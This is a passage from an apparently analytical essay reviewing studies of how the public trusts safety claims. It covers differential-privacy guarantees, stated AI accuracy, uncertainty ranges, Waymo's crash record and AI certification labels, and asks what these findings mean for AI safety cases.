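| Cummings and colleagues, survey on leaks | Risk compared with that of a bank account break-in | Imagined | Yes, for four of six leaks |
| Smart and colleagues | Number of answers changed, a bare epsilon, or nothing | Apparently real | Not detectably |
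| Nanayakkara and colleagues | Odds or sample reports | Imagined | Yes |
| Weiss and colleagues | A "1 in N" risk | Imagined | Yes |
| *Models Matter* | Who could see the data | Imagined | Yes |

The browsing study is the exception, and the simplest explanation is that its participants were less worried. In the manager study, over 75% were concerned or very concerned about retaliation, because the researchers wrote a threat into the scenario. Most people in the browsing study were happy to share anyway. If protection matters only to people who are worried, and few participants are, the average response will show little sensitivity to the strength of the guarantee, however well the worried people respond to it.

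The information was also harder to use than the odds in the manager study. People could see from those odds what the manager would probably believe in each case, but someone who learns that about 98 of her 200 answers will change still has to work out that a stranger could then tell almost nothing about her.

Another possible explanation is that people respond to the strength of a guarantee when they imagine a decision but not when they make one. Smart and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's views of a risk predicted what they intended to disclose better than what they actually disclosed. If this explanation is right, the four studies of imagined decisions overstate how much the strength of a guarantee affects what people do. The existing experiments cannot rule it out, because the only apparently real decision was also the one that worried people least. A better test would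 ask people who are reluctant to share their data for real data, and tell them the odds.

In earlier experiments by Xiong and colleagues, descriptions of differential privacy increased sharing of sensitive information, which seems to conflict with the finding that typical descriptions don't increase sharing. But Cummings and colleagues point out that the descriptions in those experiments were longer, and that Xiong and colleagues excluded anyone who failed to understand them on a second reading. The two results are compatible if descriptions persuade people who understand them and most people in ordinary life don't understand them.

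### A safety case has no epsilon

Epsilon alone is an incomplete measure of a guarantee's strength. For *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 experts about what a privacy label for differential privacy should contain. The experts wanted it to include epsilon, but eight stressed that it must also specify whom or what the guarantee protects. For example, a company might promise to protect each user but actually protect each device, so someone with a phone and a laptop would get less protection than she expects. The experts also wanted the label to include whether the system is local or central, and a second number, delta, which allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails. They did not fully agree on what values are normal, and one worried that people would compare the numbers and draw the wrong conclusions.

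A member of the public who compared only the epsilons in the browsing and manager studies would choose the system with weaker protection. The browsing study's epsilon of 9 was strong protection because it covered 200 answers, or only about 0.04 for each. The manager study's epsilon of 4, although lower, was weak protection because it all applied to one answer.

AI safety arguments don't have even an imperfect number like this. One developer might test its chatbot's abilities thoroughly while another relies on a program that monitors conversations for signs of misuse, and experts could disagree about which developer has the stronger case. It would then be unclear which chatbot a discerning public should trust more.

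A developer could instead state a probability of disaster, but people would have less reason to rely on it than on the odds in the manager study. Anyone who accepts the assumptions about the manager can calculate 39 and 61 from an epsilon of 0.5, whereas a probability of disaster rests largely on experts' judgements. Even if the public's trust matched the stated probability exactly, it would be only as well founded as those judgements.

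The privacy experiments also assumed that the system worked as described. *Models Matter* acknowledges that a label could mislead people if the organisation's software contained an error, and recommends audits and formal verification to prevent this. Nobody has tested whether lay people trust a guarantee less when no outsider has checked the software behind it.

Still, researchers can test premise 3 without a number. Participants in *Models Matter* never saw an epsilon, and the local system was stronger because it prevented everything the central one did and more. Two safety cases for the town's driverless bus could differ in the same way if one covered pedestrians only by day and the other by day and night.

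## Stated probabilities and safety statistics

Few AI developers can offer a guarantee whose strength is a single number like epsilon, but many can offer statistics. The town with the driverless bus could report the bus's accuracy, such as that it recognises 99% of the pedestrians in its tests, or compare its risk with that of human drivers, such as that it has 80% fewer crashes. It could also admit how uncertain a figure is, for instance that the true reduction in crashes may be anywhere from 60% to 90%. People react differently to these kinds of information, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

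### A model that predicts second dates

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether lay people respond to a model's stated accuracy, and whether they still do after seeing the model at work. For each of 40 real speed dates, 1,994 Americans read about the two people, guessed whether one of them wanted to see the other again, saw a model's guess, and could then change their own.

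Some participants learned nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of people in an earlier test. Everyone saw the same 40 guesses. The stated accuracies were still true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies and picked dates on which all four agreed. After 20 dates, participants learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

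Before seeing these scores, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who had read 60% or 70%, or had read no figure. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer when they disagreed with it, and about 5% of the variation in how much they said they trusted it. After people saw the scores, it accounted for only about 1% of each. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

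Two further experiments varied the model's actual performance. People who had read "90%" still followed the model more than people who had read "60%" when it got all of the first 20 dates right, but not detectably more when it got only 55% of them right. The better the model's observed score, the more people followed it afterwards, whatever accuracy they had read at the start.

These participants trusted the model more when its stated accuracy was higher and revised their opinion when it did worse than they expected, which is roughly what premise 3 requires. But they had no way to judge how anyone had arrived at the figure. A company that falsely claimed 95% would have gained the same extra trust until its model failed, which takes 20 guesses with speed dates. A resident who reads that a chatbot is very unlikely to help a terrorist will probably never see a case that could show her the claim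 is wrong.

People also responded less to high stated accuracy than they should have. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), participants' final answers agreed with the model about 75% of the time when they knew nothing about its accuracy, and only about 80% of the time when they were told it was 90% or 95% accurate. These figures imply that when people disagreed with a model they believed to be nearly always right, they adopted its answer less than half the time. Someone who wanted as many correct answers as possible should have adopted it almost every time.

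He and colleagues suspected that people might not grasp what an accuracy percentage means. They gave participants a system that judged loan applications with 75% accuracy, and explained the figure to some of them with a familiar analogy. Analogies that worked slightly increased people's stated trust in the system, but across two studies with 281 and 248 participants, people did not get better at relying on the system when it was right and on themselves when it was wrong. He and colleagues concluded that people probably overestimate their own skill. That would also explain why a stated accuracy of 70% was no more persuasive than no figure in the dating experiment, since participants who thought they were right more often than that would have no reason to rely on the model.

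In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants tried to spot deceptive reviews with a machine's help. They trusted its predictions more after reading that it was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance, than after reading nothing about its accuracy. Most of this undeserved trust disappeared when the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency, giving the number of correct predictions out of a total. However, the increase in trust may not be dependable. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which used a similar task, an accuracy statement did not significantly raise trust, and in the dating experiment, stating 60% accuracy produced no more trust than stating no accuracy.

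### Ranges and hedges

Organisations that publish statistics often worry that people will trust them less if they admit to uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"), and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

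The verbal warning reduced trust in the number from 4.52 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale. With the range, trust was 4.31, and chance could explain the difference from 4.52. In a later experiment, adding only the word "estimated" had no effect, apparently because readers did not take it as a sign of uncertainty.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also read either a range of 10% to 34% or a verbal warning. The table gives the average effects as fractions of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

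| | Trust in the number, 2020 | Trust in the number, 2023 | Trust in the source, 2020 | Trust in the source, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Verbal warning | −0.55 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.09 |

An effect of −0.15 is small. About 44% of people who did not see the range would trust the number less than a typical person who saw it, compared with 50% if the range had no effect. For an effect of −0.55, the figure is about 29%. Neither of the range's effects on trust in the source was statistically significant.

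Kerr and colleagues also gave 2,309 people in Britain an estimate of current or future COVID-19 deaths. The verbal warning again reduced trust in the number, while the range did not. Van der Bles and colleagues tested the range on 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, who noticed the uncertainty but did not trust the figure less. However, *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports randomized trials in Norway and the United States in which a margin of error combined with a plain-language summary made Norwegians trust health information less. The drop among Americans was smaller and not statistically significant.

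Both teams present their results as reassurance for organisations that want to be open. That seems right for trust in the source, because a statistician deserves no less trust for admitting what she does not know. But the results are less reassuring about trust in the number itself, which ought to fall when the range is wide.

In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some participants and doubled it for others. People did not perceive the doubled range as significantly more uncertain than the halved one, although it was four times as wide. In the third, participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a "range between 17,000 and 215,000". The true fall might have been almost nothing, yet the range reduced trust in the figure by only 0.10 points, which was not significant. Other participants read the same range as "116,000 (±99,000)", and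 their trust fell by about half a point. The researchers suggest that people without further context cannot tell whether a range is wide or narrow.

This matters for AI because estimates of extreme risks are far more uncertain than unemployment figures. Allowing for a mistake in the safety argument can raise a stated risk many times over. If readers treat a range that spans a factor of a hundred much like one that spans 10%, a developer can publish an honest range and still leave them far too confident in the central estimate.

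### How safe a car people want

Self-driving cars are the best case for studying comparative risk, because companies and researchers have measured both the cars' crashes and the public's attitudes. The British government decided in 2024 that self-driving cars must be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". That December, DG Cities, which studies public attitudes to the technology, surveyed 1,000 people in Britain (Suraci, *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*). The survey found that 3.7% would use a car slightly less safe than such a driver. The share rose to 36.8% for a car equally safe, 56.5% for one slightly safer, and about three quarters for one much safer.

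These people responded strongly to safety, but the researchers had asked them to assume each level of safety. A manufacturer who told the same people that its car was much safer would first have to overcome their suspicion that it was exaggerating. The three-quarters figure is therefore closer to the share who would be willing to use the car if everybody believed the safety statistic. Even then, about one person in four would not say they were willing.

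Americans were also demanding in *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021). Of the 873 people asked about a self-driving car, only 11% would ride in one that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. The researchers' first explanation is that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as she did.

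That answer is more reasonable than it looks, because a few dangerous drivers can raise the average. Suppose nine drivers have one accident each and a tenth has eleven. The average is two, so the nine have half the average number of accidents and would be less safe in a car only 10% safer than average. But when Shariff and colleagues asked 896 other people what share of drivers they were safer than, the median answer was 76%. At most half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, so many respondents must have been wrong.

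Even so, overconfidence may not explain the high standards for self-driving cars. In an experiment with 1,925 people, researchers told half the participants that most people overrate their own driving. Those participants then rated themselves safer than 61% of drivers, compared with 73% for the others. They also accepted less safety from a human taxi driver, but did not detectably lower their demands on self-driving cars. On average, self-driving cars had to be safer than 79% of drivers, compared with 68% for a human taxi driver.

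Shariff and colleagues cite another possible reason, betrayal aversion, which means that people react especially badly when something meant to protect them causes harm. In one earlier experiment, people chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing over one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself, although the second was safer overall. Shariff and colleagues worry that when a company advertises its cars' safety, each death feels more like a betrayal. They suggest that advocates may be wrong to emphasise safety so much, though they did not test this.

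In a large American survey, people who were more worried about local driving rated AI drivers slightly better compared with humans, but they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general (Rafe and Das, 2026, *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI*). The two tendencies nearly cancelled out, so people who disliked the way their neighbours drove were less ready to welcome AI drivers than advocates might expect.

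### Waymo's record and the public's comfort

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars drove over 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It calculates that they were involved in 841 fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,025. The company puts the reduction at 95% for crashes causing serious injury or death.

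The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, has independently checked an earlier part of Waymo's record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, the rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers from 2021 to 2024. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to the company's own figure. The advantage varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's cars crashed slightly more often than human drivers, but the sample was small.

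Most Americans are nevertheless uneasy about self-driving cars. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car*, published by a centre at the University of Texas, reports on a survey of 8,567 adults conducted in February and March 2026. Only 24.7% said they would be comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, and about one in five trusted AI-powered transport to be more reliable. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over those six years but more comfortable with fully automated trains. Their most common worry was that the technology would malfunction.

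About three quarters of people in the British survey said they would use a car that they assumed was much safer than a careful driver, while a quarter of Americans were comfortable with the self-driving cars that exist now. Some of the gap must come from differences between the countries and the questions, since people can be willing to use a car without feeling comfortable in it. The American surveys also asked about self-driving cars in general, and other companies' cars may deserve less trust than Waymo's. But much of the gap could also come from people who have never heard of Waymo's record or don't believe it.

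Among people who had ridden in a self-driving car, 72% were happy to ride in one alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. These riders were only 7% of adults and were disproportionately young, male and well educated, so many were probably comfortable with the cars before their first ride.

A ride is also poor evidence about crashes. Human drivers have 4.06 crashes per million miles, and a car that crashed 100 times as often would still complete more than 99 in 100 ten-mile trips without a reportable crash. A rider can learn that the car brakes smoothly and waits for pedestrians, which may be some evidence of safety. But if a smooth ride alone convinced her that the car was safe, she would have been convinced just as easily in a much more dangerous car.

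### Whether low trust is a mistake

Someone who knows Waymo's figures may still have good reasons for doubt. For example, she might see a video of several driverless taxis entering a freeway construction site without hurting anyone. That incident would not change the injury count.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, argued in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge self-driving cars by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video". He is right about the risk of crashing on a city street, but such a video would still be evidence about something the statistics may not cover. Early in 2026, Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers covered surface streets but not freeways, so anyone who felt safer on a freeway because of it would have been relying on data from other roads.

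Such a video is also more worrying for a fleet than for human drivers because Waymo's cars share software, so a fault in one may be a fault in all of them. One person misreading a road closure gives little reason to expect thousands of others to do the same. A good average over past miles is weaker evidence against a rare failure that affects many cars at once, or against a fault introduced by a later update.

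Deaths are too rare for Waymo's record to show much about the risk of death in its cars. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023, according to a safety group quoted in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, and Rafe and Das cite an estimate of 36,640 road deaths in 2025. That is a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. Ordinary drivers would have roughly a one in 20 chance of covering that distance without a death, so even a record with no deaths would barely show that the cars were better. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate that firm evidence about relative safety could take billions of miles. The figures for serious injuries are encouraging, but they do not rule out an unusual kind of disaster.

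The safety group also objects that Waymo has driven only a tiny fraction of the miles that humans drive in a year. This objection is weaker, because the precision of a crash rate depends on the number of miles and crashes in the sample and hardly at all on the number outside it. Another objection is that a crash involving an empty taxi can injure fewer people. Waymo replies that this is unlikely to explain such a large reduction. The Institute's finding supports Waymo's reply, since a crash can be worth reporting to the police even if nobody is hurt.

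Waymo also has an obvious interest in the result, and a person who knows only that a taxi company calls its taxis safe has good reason to discount the claim. She has less reason once she learns that the insurers' institute found much the same. The institute had to piece its comparison together from patchy national data, though. *Rise of the machines*, its full study, warns that reading and coding incident reports one by one cannot keep up as the fleets grow. Without better official data, outsiders may find it harder to check the companies' figures in future.

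Some people avoid driverless cars for reasons unrelated to crashes. UC San Diego's *Americans Don’t Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes an analysis of 4,631 adults' survey answers from November 2021, when few people could have ridden in a driverless car. About 85% expected the cars to cost drivers their jobs, and over 46% expected them to widen the gap between rich and poor. In the 2026 survey, three quarters of Americans wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and this held whether or not they had ridden in a self-driving car. Crash statistics don't address these concerns, and a person who avoids robotaxis because her brother drives a cab is not underestimating their safety.

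Someone in Phoenix would be wrong to believe that a Waymo car is more likely than an ordinary driver to injure her on a city street. The surveys do not show how many people believe this, because they measured comfort and general trust, not beliefs about crash rates. A better survey would ask people to estimate how often Waymo's cars and human drivers crash. An experiment could then give a random half of them the Institute's figures and test whether their estimates and willingness to ride changed. Some participants could see the same figures attributed to Waymo.

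### One in a million

Waymo's percentages describe fairly common events, but safety cases for reactors, aircraft and advanced AI involve probabilities such as one in a million, which few people grasp intuitively. In an experiment by Barilli and others, described by He and colleagues, people rated how serious a risk seemed on a seven-point scale. They rated a risk of 1 in 100 at 3.5 and a risk of 1 in 900 at 3.1, hardly a difference, although the first risk is nine times as large.

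When Barilli and colleagues added an analogy about drawing a red ball from a jar, the ratings fell to 2.5 and 2.1. The analogy made both risks seem smaller but no easier to tell apart, and it changed the ratings more than a ninefold difference in risk did. A company with a higher risk than a rival's could take advantage of this, because a well-chosen comparison might improve its reputation more than making its product safer would.

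Other comparisons have worked better, but mainly for people who are good with numbers. In a study by Pighin and colleagues, analogies helped these people distinguish more clearly between risks of 1 in 110, 1 in 770 and 1 in 5,390, but did not help people who were poor with numbers. Keller and colleagues used a risk ladder, a picture that arranges risks in order of size. The ladder was enough for people who were good with numbers, but others also needed analogies.

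One simple remedy is to give every risk the same denominator. The three risks in Pighin's study are about 91, 13 and 2 in 10,000, so readers can easily see which is largest and by roughly how much. When the risks are written in the form "1 in 5,390", the smallest risk has the largest number.

People also need to know what a stated probability refers to. Suppose the town announces a one in a million chance of serious injury on the bus. If that means per ride, a woman who rides twice a day for 50 years takes 36,500 rides, and her chance of a serious injury is about 3.6%. If it means per passenger per year, her chance over the same 50 years is 1 in 20,000. The first risk is about 700 times the second, and a resident who read only "one in a million" could not tell which she was accepting.

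Crash rates are easier to grasp on the scale of a lifetime. At the rates in the Institute's study, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would have a reportable crash about once every 25 years, and a Waymo car driving the same distance would have one about once every 78 years. This comparison also shows the risk of human driving, which people often misjudge. In DG Cities' survey, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711. Someone who believed the average guess would expect a 10% reduction to spare about 1,100 people a year, when it would spare almost 3,000.

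A probability of an AI disaster is harder to translate, because no comparable systems have run long enough to provide a rate. A developer could restate one in ten million per year as "once in ten million years", but this sounds like a count of past events when it is an expert judgement. Waymo's rates come from counted crashes, and a reader who sees the two together can't tell that the developer's figure deserves much less confidence unless the publisher explains where it came from.

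## Certification labels and trust after a certified system fails

A resident who can't judge a developer's figure of one in ten million can still look for a certification label, but the label should reassure her only if an unsafe system would have had trouble getting it.

### How a label can separate good systems from bad ones

The economist George Akerlof called a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones a "market for lemons", after the slang for a bad used car. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that AI has become such a market. Suppose half of the medical chatbots on sale are reliable and worth €100 a year to a clinic, and the rest are worth €20. A clinic that can't tell them apart will pay at most €60, the average of the two values. If a reliable chatbot costs its maker €70 a year to run, the maker loses money and withdraws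 it. Only bad chatbots remain, even though clinics would have paid enough for a reliable one if they could have recognised it.

Signalling theory describes a way out. A reliable maker can do something visible that an unreliable maker would not find worthwhile, such as earning a label. This works if

cost to a reliable maker < gain from the label < cost to an unreliable maker

Imagine that a label brings in €40,000 a year in extra sales. A reliable maker pays €10,000 for an audit and passes. An unreliable maker would have to spend another €90,000 on repairs before it could pass, so it doesn't apply. (If it did make the repairs, its label would be accurate.)

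A certification fee alone doesn't separate reliable makers from unreliable ones, because both can pay it equally easily. Websites usually pay between $2,500 and $75,000 a year for web seals, the labels that online shops display, according to *Why so skeptical* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024). A higher fee would mostly keep out small companies. For a label to distinguish good products from bad ones, the audit has to be hard for a bad product to pass.

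If the audit is easy to pass, a label can be a sign that a system is unreliable. A famous maker with satisfied customers might gain only €5,000 from a label, while an obscure one with a doubtful product gains €40,000. At a price of €10,000, only the obscure maker buys it, which economists call adverse selection. The lax certifier imagined earlier passed 90% of reliable systems and 60% of unreliable ones, so its label was weak evidence of reliability as long as every maker applied. But suppose that only 100 of 500 reliable makers apply, along with all 500 unreliable ones. The certifier then labels 90 reliable systems and 300 unreliable ones. Only 23% of labelled systems are reliable, compared with 67% of the others, so a buyer should prefer a system without the label.

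The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a lenient trust seal were less trustworthy than websites without it. Lins and colleagues report that the US Federal Trade Commission fined TRUSTe, a well-known issuer of privacy seals, $200,000 for letting more than 1,000 websites display its seal without adequate checks. The fine was less than $200 per website, under a tenth of the lowest annual price that Lins and colleagues give for a seal.

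Web seals also encouraged customers to believe more than the issuer had checked. An issuer typically examines whether a company protects data, keeps its systems secure or delivers what it sells, but companies display the seal partly to persuade customers that they are competent, well-meaning and honest in general. A shop that encrypts its customers' card numbers properly can still sell them defective products.

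### Experiments with labels for AI

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested a real label, the Digital Trust Label of the non-profit Swiss Digital Initiative foundation. Outside auditors check a product against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and a committee then reviews the auditors' report.

The 302 participants matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each picked one high-stakes AI system (for diagnosing illnesses, screening job applicants or approving loans) and one low-stakes system (for recommending music, planning routes or comparing prices). They rated both systems, read about the label, and then rated them again as if both systems had earned it. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes systems and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness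 to use the systems rose by 8.4 points for the high-stakes ones and 4.6 points for the low-stakes ones. Participants still trusted labeled high-stakes systems less than unlabeled low-stakes ones.

These increases probably overstate what a label would do on a real product. Participants answered the same questions twice with little but the label in between, and the survey had just asked whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, so many could have guessed what the researchers expected. No control group rated the systems twice without hearing of the label, so the effect of guessing can't be separated from the effect of the label.

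The label also does not show how often the AI is right. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 other people, some of whom would have liked this information. One wanted to know whether the AI had been correct 99% of the time or only 80%. Under "reliability", the label requires, for example, that the provider safeguard the continuity of the service, but a diagnostic program could run without interruption and still misdiagnose patients. Some interviewees feared that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

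*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided the before-and-after problem by showing a certification label to some people and not to others. In the first two experiments, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. A simple label stated that MyJob was certified as trustworthy AI, and a detailed one added seven European guidelines for trustworthy AI. The third experiment used the detailed label and added systems that judged university applications or recommended music and television series. The table gives the labels' effects in points on seven-point scales.

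| Experiment | Participants | Label | Trust in the system's competence | Trust in its goodwill and integrity | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232 | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2 | 232 | Detailed | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 3 (low stakes) | 846 | Detailed | +0.77 | +0.99 | +0.55 |

Every effect was statistically significant. Raising the stakes did not significantly change the label's effect in the third experiment, although people in the Swiss survey had responded somewhat more to a label when the stakes were high.

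The goodwill column is the strangest, since it includes a question about whether "MyJob cares about my well-being". A certificate might be a reason to think that MyJob treats applicants fairly, but hardly that a program for filtering job applications cares about them. The label seems to have improved people's impression of the whole system, well beyond what an auditor could have checked.

Other studies found that seals had little effect on trust. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, although trust did increase among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted verification, even though they understood seals for formal verification the least. *Explained or Certified* (Szymczyk, Szczuka and colleagues, 2025) compared seals with explanations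 of how an AI system works. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, a consultancy, the explanations improved understanding among the 436 participants, but the seal had no effect on trust.

### Why the results conflict

Differences in how much participants trust the issuer could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a label raises trust by one point among people who trust its issuer and has no effect on anyone else. It would then raise average trust by 0.8 points in a sample where 80% trust the issuer and by 0.2 points where 20% do, and a study of ordinary size could easily miss the smaller effect. De Almeida and colleagues gave their label a highly credible issuer. In their third experiment, participants read that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria from a European Commission expert group.

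Part of the effect measured in that experiment may also come from suspicion of the unlabelled systems used for comparison. Each came with the statement that it "has not received a certification label", after a sentence explaining that some systems had. On a real website, an unlabelled product just has no label, and most visitors won't notice. By contrast, trust did not rise in the robo-advisor experiment, where the certificate carried a warning that it did not ensure that the program worked correctly.

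The samples also differed. De Almeida and colleagues recruited people for their first two experiments through social media and direct messages, and most were in their twenties and well educated. The same simple label for the same imaginary program had roughly twice as large an effect in the second experiment as in the first. In the third, which used a sample chosen to represent the British population, the detailed label raised trust in a system's competence by less than a third as much as in the second. The result from the third experiment is probably the best guide to how the public would respond, although it still relies on an imaginary product and an emphatic description.

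So a label can raise trust if people notice it, read a favourable account of it and believe the issuer. This supports premise 2 more strongly than the experiments on proofs do. It gives little support to premise 3, because none of these experiments compared a strict certifier with a lax one. The closest comparison is between the simple and detailed labels. The detailed label raised trust further by listing principles, though it gave no sign of a more thorough audit. People in the password survey even welcomed certification by a body the researchers had invented.

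Some consumers do question labels. In an online experiment with 757 people, Lins and colleagues found that participants became sceptical of a web seal when they perceived the seal as unreliable or its issuer as not credible. Sceptical participants tended to think that the website was trying to manipulate them, mistrusted it more and felt less protected. A weak label can therefore backfire, as premise 3 requires, but only if people find out that it is weak. Consumers could not see which websites TRUSTe had failed to check. If scepticism spread from bad seals to good ones, honest companies would also be unable to use seals to signal their quality, and buyers would again be unable to tell good sellers from bad, as in the market for lemons.

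### What a missing label means

De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a certified system trusted an uncertified one less, and were less willing to use it, than people who had seen no certified system.

Whether buyers are right to distrust unlabelled systems depends on how many makers apply for certification. Suppose 500 reliable and 500 unreliable systems undergo a strict audit that passes 90% of the reliable ones and 5% of the unreliable ones. Of the 525 systems left without a label, only 50 are reliable, so a buyer should be about 10% confident in an unlabelled system. But if only one maker in ten applies, whatever the quality of its product, about 48% of unlabelled systems are reliable, close to the 50% in the whole market. Distrusting unlabelled systems would therefore be unfair to honest makers until the label had become standard, when it would be sensible.

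Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, found that people trusted unlabelled products as much as products labelled as having intermediate data security and privacy. The 102 participants, whose average age was 27, rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first with no label and then with labels showing low, intermediate or high data security and privacy.

Pfeuffer considers this unjustified, since participants knew nothing about how the unlabelled products handled data. But if most products have no label, the middle of the range is a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing about a product. That guess becomes a mistake when makers can choose whether to display their grade, because a maker that expects a low grade would do better to show none and let customers assume an intermediate one.

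### Labels with several levels

A label with several levels can show how well a system did, not just whether it passed. In Pfeuffer's study, participants' trust rose and their anxiety fell with each higher level, and they were willing to pay more for products with better grades. The study was small, but its data were about 10⁴⁴ times as likely if the level affected trust as if it did not, which is overwhelming evidence of an effect.

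People trusted products more when the label gave grades in words than when it showed the same grades in traffic-light colours. However, they were willing to pay more for a better grade when it appeared in colour.

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) repeated the test with 100 people, adding product photographs and brand logos to make it more realistic. The traffic light now gave an overall grade for trustworthiness, based on seven criteria from the European Commission. Higher grades again increased people's trust, and also their intention to use the product and the price they thought it was worth, but did not change their opinion of the brand. If that holds for real companies, a manufacturer could sell a badly graded voice assistant without harming the reputation of its other products.

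Pfeuffer's two experiments come closer to premise 3 than the other studies do, because people trusted a product more when its label gave it a better grade. But each participant saw every grade, which made the differences hard to miss, and had no reason to doubt the grades. A certifier that gave every client the top grade would presumably have won them all just as much trust. Using several grades doesn't make a certifier honest, though it lets an honest one report more of what it knows.

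An overall grade can also hide information that a buyer needs. Two voice assistants might both score "intermediate", one because it protects recordings well but often misunderstands requests, and the other because it understands requests well but protects recordings poorly. The first would be the better choice for discussing one's health, and the second for setting a kitchen timer.

### When a certified system makes mistakes

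In 2026, Magdalena Wischnewski and others presented an experiment that, unlike these, let people use a certified product and see it go wrong. It varied both whether an AI system had a certificate and how reliably it worked. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises the results. The 644 participants used an AI system that was supposed to identify bacterial infestation. Before they used it, those who had read that it was certified trusted it more than the others did (an average of 3.53 against 3.19) and were less watchful (3.67 against 3.87).

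Once people had used the system, its reliability influenced their trust and watchfulness most, and the certificate no longer directly affected either. But people were more disappointed when a certified system performed badly than when an uncertified one did, and that disappointment lowered their trust.

A certificate can affect trust in ways other than disappointment, so certified systems do not necessarily end up less trusted than uncertified ones after a failure. If the certificate itself still added 0.2 points to trust after the failure, and the extra disappointment took away 0.2, people would trust both systems equally. The results do suggest that a certificate gives a bad system only a temporary advantage when users can see its mistakes.

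A larger fall in trust would not be an overreaction in itself, since a certified system starts from a higher level. Suppose that a user is rightly 95% confident that a certified system is reliable and 50% confident in an uncertified one, and that a reliable system gets 5% of cases wrong while an unreliable one gets 30% wrong. Each mistake is then six times as likely to come from an unreliable system. Bayes' rule gives the confidence that remains after one and two mistakes in a row:

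| | Before use | First case wrong | First two cases wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 95% | 76% | 35% |
| Uncertified | 50% | 14% | 3% |

After two mistakes, the user should have lost 60 points of confidence in the certified system and 47 in the uncertified one, but she should still trust the certified one more. If people end up trusting it less after the same mistakes, they are overreacting, unless they have come to suspect that its certificate is worse than none, as the seal Edelman studied was.

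A failure is also evidence about the certifier. If a strict certifier and a lax one each examined 1,000 systems, as in the earlier example, 325 unreliable systems would carry a label, 300 of them from the lax certifier. Someone who finds that a labelled system is unreliable can be about 92% sure that the lax certifier passed it, even if she had no idea beforehand which certifier it was. She should then be less confident in the other systems that certifier has passed. If the public blamed only the product, a careless certifier could keep selling labels. An experiment could test whether people also lose confidence in the certifier by letting them use one certified system that fails and then asking about another with the same label.

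In the robo-advisor experiment, neither the certificate nor the proof clearly changed how much trust people lost in the program after a bad investment. The certificate had not raised trust in the program to begin with, so it probably had not raised expectations that a loss could then disappoint.

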